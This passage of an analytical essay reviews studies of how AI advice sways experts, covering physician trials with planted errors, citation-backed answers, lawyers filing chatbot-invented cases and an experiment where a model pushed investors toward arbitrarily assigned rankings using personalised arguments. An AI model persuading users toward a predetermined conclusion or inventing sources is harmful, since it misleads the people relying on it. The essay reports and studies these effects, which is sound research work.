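GPT-4 had a clearer effect in a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians worked on five cases about managing a patient's care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to the model raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case. The disappointing result from 2023 is therefore poor evidence that physicians ignore chatbots in general.

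### Changing the order of work

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, made it harder for physicians to ask a poor question by having them paste each case into a customised version of GPT-4. Of the 70 physicians, 27 consulted the AI before answering. The other 43 answered first with their usual resources, then pasted in their answer along with the case and received a comparison of their opinion with the AI's.

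Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who first answered on their own scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the AI's answer. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the preprint gives both figures).

Everett and colleagues used the case format and marking scheme from Goh and colleagues' trial, but their physicians reliably received a full answer, and they used it. This makes it more likely that the earlier result came from physicians asking poor questions than from their ignoring the advice. The trials are not exactly comparable, though, because Everett and colleagues also gave a demonstration and more of their physicians used AI regularly. The rise from 75% to 82% may also be partly due to physicians looking at the case a second time.

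Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 asked the AI no further questions, yet all 14 changed their answers in some way. Across all 43, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem that software for reading scans does not usually have. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging from the transcripts, its analysis seemed to draw on that answer anyway. A physician who makes a mistake and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same mistake back with supporting arguments. The model's errors would then be correlated with the physician's, making its advice less useful.

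Years of experience did not significantly affect scores in this trial. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 physicians, also found that seniority made no significant difference to how much a language model helped (*p* = 0.10), but warns that its sample was too small to rule one out.

### Deliberately wrong answers

These trials used the models' ordinary answers, which were mostly good. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the model's recommendations. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations.

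Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
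| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

Both groups had the same kind of training. Unlike the radiologists shown wrong suggestions on mammograms, they saw the same cases with right and wrong advice. The gap between the groups is therefore strong evidence that experts are not immune to the advice.

The averages also understate the effect on accuracy for the three patients with wrong recommendations. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three patients, its accuracy on those with wrong recommendations must have been about 62%, or 29 points lower.

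However, over-reliance may not explain all of that drop. The second group received bad advice and also missed out on good advice, and no group worked without AI. If unaided physicians would have diagnosed 75% of those three patients correctly, for example, the bad advice would account for 13 of the 29 points and the lack of good advice for the other 16. All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it. The abstract gives no results by experience, so it is unclear whether senior physicians resisted the errors better.

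A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations to 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors for three of six patients. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

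The warnings seem to have helped, but the traffic lights were also algorithmic advice. Physicians may have resisted one model's errors partly because they trusted three other models.

### Answers with citations

Another possible safeguard is to show physicians the sources behind an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this on 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years since residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a tool that finds passages in textbooks and guidelines and has a language model answer from them. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

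Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These specialists' response depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
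| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues argue that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. If so, citations that are supposed to let physicians check an answer can discourage them from checking it.

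Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its sources more generously. The researchers did not randomly vary citation quality, and there were only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The table is good evidence that these specialists were open to influence, but weaker evidence that the citations influenced them.

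In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from the model, and showing them its chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect. An unchanged answer could also mean that the physician sensibly ignored the response.

### Invented cases in court filings

The passages CORA cited were real, but language models can also invent sources. Lawyers have repeatedly cited invented court decisions in their filings.

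The best-known legal example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Their brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had about 30 years' experience. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was. However, the dispute involved an international air-travel treaty and his firm worked mainly in state courts, so parts of the case were unfamiliar to him.

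Lawyers at large firms have made the same mistake. In May 2025, a retired judge serving as court-appointed special master in Lacey v. State Farm, a California case, ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 after they filed a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong. One lawyer had used AI tools to prepare an outline, and colleagues at the other firm worked from it without checking the citations. The special master wrote that the cited cases had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up and found that some did not exist.

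Judges do not always check that cited cases exist. In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two fictitious decisions, which the appeal judges suspected had come from AI.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Many of them involve filings by people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of misled lawyers.

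It also can't show how often lawyers are misled, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer caught the errors in time. Five hundred bad filings would be one in 10 if people had used AI for 5,000 filings, but one in 10,000 if they had used it for 5 million. Courts and opposing lawyers must also miss some invented cases, so the number of bad filings is uncertain too.

The rulings prove that lawyers can be misled in their own profession. The lawyers could easily have found the errors, because checking whether a case exists takes a search and no special legal judgement. Like the pilots who acted on a false fire warning, they had better evidence available and did not use it. But lawyers who ask a chatbot for cases usually have no earlier answer to abandon, so the rulings are stronger evidence that experts fail to check advice than that they let it overrule their own judgement.

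### Feeling influenced and being influenced

Experts may not know how much a language model has affected them. For *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai recruited 240 US investors online, who ranked three anonymised drug-company stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again. The researchers measured both how influenced the investors felt and how much their rankings changed.

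The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's own ranking. The three stocks were similarly good investments, so there was no correct order. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock would have to move, which gives 0 for identical rankings and 4 for the most different ones.

Participants rated their own investment experience. The higher-expertise group had 79 people who called themselves advanced and nine who called themselves expert. They were private investors in an online study, not a sample of finance professionals.

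| | Higher expertise (88 people) | Lower expertise (152 people) | Size of the gap (*d*) | *p* after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt influence, from 1 to 7 | 4.29 | 5.14 | −0.47 | 0.006 |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.96 | 1.40 | −0.28 | 0.167 |
| Shift in willingness to invest towards the AI's ranking | 20.3 | 31.7 | −0.30 | 0.123 |
| Share who changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% | – | 0.184 |

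The more experienced investors felt significantly less influenced. They also moved less on every measure, but those differences were smaller and not statistically significant after the correction.

The AI certainly influenced the more experienced investors too. Its ranking was unrelated to participants' own, so random second thoughts would have moved them away from it about as often as towards it. Participants' rankings started an average of 2.65 away from the AI's. If that average held for both groups, the more experienced investors moved about 36% of the way to the AI's ranking and the others about 53%. These percentages are comparable to a weight on advice.

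The gap in felt influence was larger than the gap in movement, but this does not establish that experts underestimate how much AI affects them. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the two gaps differed, and the plausible ranges overlap heavily. With groups of this size, the true gap could be roughly anywhere from −0.74 to −0.20 for felt influence and from −0.54 to −0.02 for movement.

Movement was also a cruder measure, because it could take only a few values and about one in seven participants agreed with the AI from the start and so could not move closer. This noise makes a standardised gap look smaller, even if expertise affects felt and actual influence equally.

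Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income and values. It used the same evidence and method of assigning rankings for both halves. Personalizing the arguments raised average movement from 0.98 to 1.48 (about 0.32 standard deviations) and felt influence from 4.46 to 5.20 (0.41 standard deviations). The gap was again larger for felt influence, although these groups differed in how the AI argued, not in expertise.

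The same comparison suggests that people's reports of influence are somewhat informative. Those who received personalised arguments moved further and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. People's sense of having been influenced may therefore be a better guide to how far they moved than their opinion of the AI.

Experts who say they are less easily swayed than beginners may well be right, but they may still be influenced by the advice. The more experienced investors did not claim to be independent of it, since their average of 4.29 was slightly above the middle of the scale.

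Experts who say the advice did not influence them are making a claim about what they would have decided without it, which they cannot observe. Such accounts can be sincere but wrong, as when pilots "remembered" signs of a fire that had never appeared. Researchers could test these claims by comparing how much each expert's answer changed with how much the expert thought it had changed. Group averages cannot show whether the experts who felt uninfluenced were the ones who kept their original answers.

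## What reviews of many studies find

Most experiments on experts and advice include few experts, so chance easily affects their results. Reviews can help by gathering many experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies in which health professionals used AI advice on tasks within their field. The studies were published between June 2013 and May 2025, and each had at least 30 participants. Thirty-four examined expertise, usually measured by years of experience or level of training.

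| What researchers compared | Lower for experts | Similar, or no clear relationship | Higher for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's recommendations | 5 studies | 5 studies | 0 studies |
| Improvement in performance with the AI | 6 studies | 9 studies | 2 studies |
| Trust in the AI, or belief that it helps | 4 studies | 1 study | 0 studies |

The first row gives some support to the weak form of the claim but not the strong form, because experts who agree with software less often than novices may still follow much of its advice. Jackson and colleagues also report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested this.

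Some of the counts are uncertain. Jackson and colleagues' 2025 preprint counted 11 studies of clinicians' actions. Experts followed advice less in four, and the other seven found no clear relationship, but the preprint cited only three studies for those seven. The peer-reviewed version changed the counts to five and five. Its performance counts add up to 17, although its discussion refers to 16 studies.

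The fifth study in which experts supposedly agreed less is Gaube and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, which the preprint had not counted. It fits this group poorly, because when the AI's advice came with arrows, radiologists' diagnoses matched it more often than other doctors' did. Without it, only four studies support the weak claim.

Two studies, with 265 and 40 participants, found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. In their preprint, Jackson and colleagues list ten studies that examined both expertise and whether the advice was correct, but they do not report how many of these compared experts' and non-experts' responses to wrong advice. This makes the two results in experts' favour hard to interpret.

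Experts may underestimate how much software can help them. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, many experts thought AI would improve accuracy only for less experienced clinicians. But in nine of the studies that Jackson and colleagues counted, experts improved about as much as non-experts, and in two they improved more.

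Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be "naturally appropriate" at the group level, because experts trust AI less and have less to gain from it. This is plausible where experts do gain less, but most of the performance studies did not find that they do. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

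Experts who agree with the software less often can still benefit from it as much. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 participants in an experiment on dermatologists. According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts agreed with the AI less often, but it improved their performance to a similar degree. This could happen if experts mainly rejected bad advice, or if they needed fewer corrections.

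### What "no clear relationship" can mean

Jackson and colleagues counted studies instead of averaging their results. Such a count can make a consistent effect look inconsistent, because small studies often miss real differences.

Suppose experts give advice less weight than non-experts by 0.3 standard deviations, close to the gap Rahman and colleagues measured among investors. The median study in the review had 86 participants. If half were experts, a study of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. Of ten such studies, typically about three would report that experts follow advice less and seven would report no clear relationship, even though the effect was the same in all ten. If the true difference were 0.4 standard deviations, the split would be close to five and five.

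If experts and non-experts responded identically, only about one study in 20 would find a significant difference, and either direction would be equally likely. A difference in four or five studies out of ten, always in the same direction, is therefore better evidence for the weak claim than the even split suggests. But selective publication could produce the same pattern, because researchers may be more likely to report a difference between groups when they find one.

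Studies can also reach different results because they measure different things. Of the 18 studies that recorded what clinicians did, eight counted how often clinicians agreed with the AI, and seven measured how often or how far clinicians changed their answers. These measures can give opposite results when experts are more accurate than novices.

The invented example below has 100 cases with two possible diagnoses each. The software is right in 80 cases, its errors are unrelated to either person's, and each person switches to its answer in half the cases where they disagree with it.

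| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the person gets right alone | 80 | 60 |
| Cases where the person first disagrees with the software | 32 | 44 |
| Cases where the person switches to its answer | 16 | 22 |
| Cases where the person finally agrees with it | 84 | 78 |

The two people respond to disagreement in exactly the same way, but the expert would appear to follow advice more if researchers counted agreement and less if they counted switches. This may partly explain why skin cancer experts changed fewer of their diagnoses than beginners did in Tschandl and colleagues' study. The researchers counted changes as a share of all diagnoses, and experts probably disagreed with the AI less often to begin with.

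### Practice does not remove automation bias

An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), covers a wider range of automated systems. It includes studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it requires. Both experts and people without experience showed these problems. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

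This is evidence against the strong claim, but the weak one could still be true, since both problems may be milder in experts. "Prevent" is also a demanding standard. The training that Skitka and colleagues tested, for example, reduced one type of error but did not eliminate it.

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to attention. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. If so, knowing the field would offer limited protection, as it did for the pilots who acted on a false fire warning.

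If attention is the main cause, many experiments may underestimate the problem, because a doctor who volunteers for a study usually considers one case at a time, without a ringing phone or a full waiting room. Jackson and colleagues describe one experiment, with 104 physicians, that did impose time pressure. Time pressure made physicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone, but with AI they performed as well as physicians who were not rushed. Relying more on the software helped them here, but it would be dangerous when the software was wrong.

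### When working with AI beats working alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) averaged the results of 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

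On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Comparing experts' performance with and without AI is a useful test of whether they ignore it, because those who did would perform equally well either way. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues report that AI improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations for experts and 0.63 for non-experts. Some of the figures for these two groups are inconsistent, since one confidence interval excludes zero but is listed with a *p*-value of 0.257, and another includes zero but is listed with a *p*-value of 0.006. Entries may have been swapped, but that would make little difference here because the two averages are so close.

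This is strong evidence that AI influences experts, though the size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found that AI helped people. Some experiments also tested the same people with and without AI, so practice or a second look may account for part of the gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that experts and non-experts working with an algorithm both did worse than the better of the person or the algorithm alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. They found no significant difference between the two groups, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The comparison also measures performance, not how far people moved toward the advice, so the groups could have the same average even if one rejected too much good advice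 and the other accepted too much bad advice.

### Being better than the software

Whether people were better at the task than the AI mattered much more. When they were, people working with AI did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Goh and colleagues' trial fits the second pattern, because the chatbot alone outscored the physicians who used it.

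Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
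| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation supports their explanation. It assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that people never changed an answer when both were right. On those assumptions, when only the person or only the AI was right, people would have chosen the correct answer about 60% of the time for hotel reviews and 86% of the time for birds. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel review cases. The true figures could be quite different if people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

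However, the overall pattern could appear without any difference in judgement. Suppose everyone gives all advice, good or bad, a weight of 0.3, which is roughly what people give another person's estimate. An expert with a typical error of 5 who receives advice with a typical error of 10 ends up with an error of about 4.6, which is better than either alone, because a low weight happens to suit an accurate person. A novice with a typical error of 20 who receives the same advice ends up with an error of about 14.3, which is better than the novice alone but worse than the advice.

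Under either explanation, the same specialist may be in the position of an expert on one task and a novice on another, depending on how accurate the software is at each.

### Weaknesses the studies share

These studies define "expert" differently. In Jackson and colleagues' review, some studies compared subspecialists with other fully trained physicians, while others compared fully trained physicians with residents or students. The same physician could count as an expert in one study and a non-expert in another. In the experiment with IT support workers, moving the line between experts and non-experts reversed the result.

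Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants because smaller studies are unlikely to give reliable results about differences between people. They excluded 222 articles at the full-text stage for having too few. This rule would also exclude Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists and Roser and colleagues' study of 22 endoscopists. But a study can meet the minimum with only a few experts, and the sizes of the two groups being compared matter more than the total.

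Researchers also differ in whether they ask for a first judgement before showing the advice. In one reviewed study of 56 clinicians, performance was higher when the AI's recommendation came first. If experts are more attached to their first answers than novices are, asking for those answers could make experts look more resistant to advice than they would be at work.

Twelve of the 45 studies used simulated AI, in which researchers controlled the advice. Real software tends to fail on hard cases, so the cases where it gives wrong advice are often harder than those where it gives right advice. Simulation can avoid this problem because researchers can show different people right and wrong advice about the same case. But the researchers also decide how frequent and how plausible the errors are, and both choices affect how easily an expert will spot them.

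Most of the medical studies were about diagnosis, where clinicians and researchers usually agree on what counts as a right answer. The results may not carry over to decisions such as sentencing, where an expert may reject a recommendation because it doesn't serve their aims.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one tracked how people's use of AI changed over time. In that study, intensive-care nurses followed delirium guidelines more closely over the course of a two-week trial. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, responded less to risk scores as time passed. An afternoon-long experiment could miss either change. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI, so they provide no evidence on whether such feedback would help experts learn when to trust the software.
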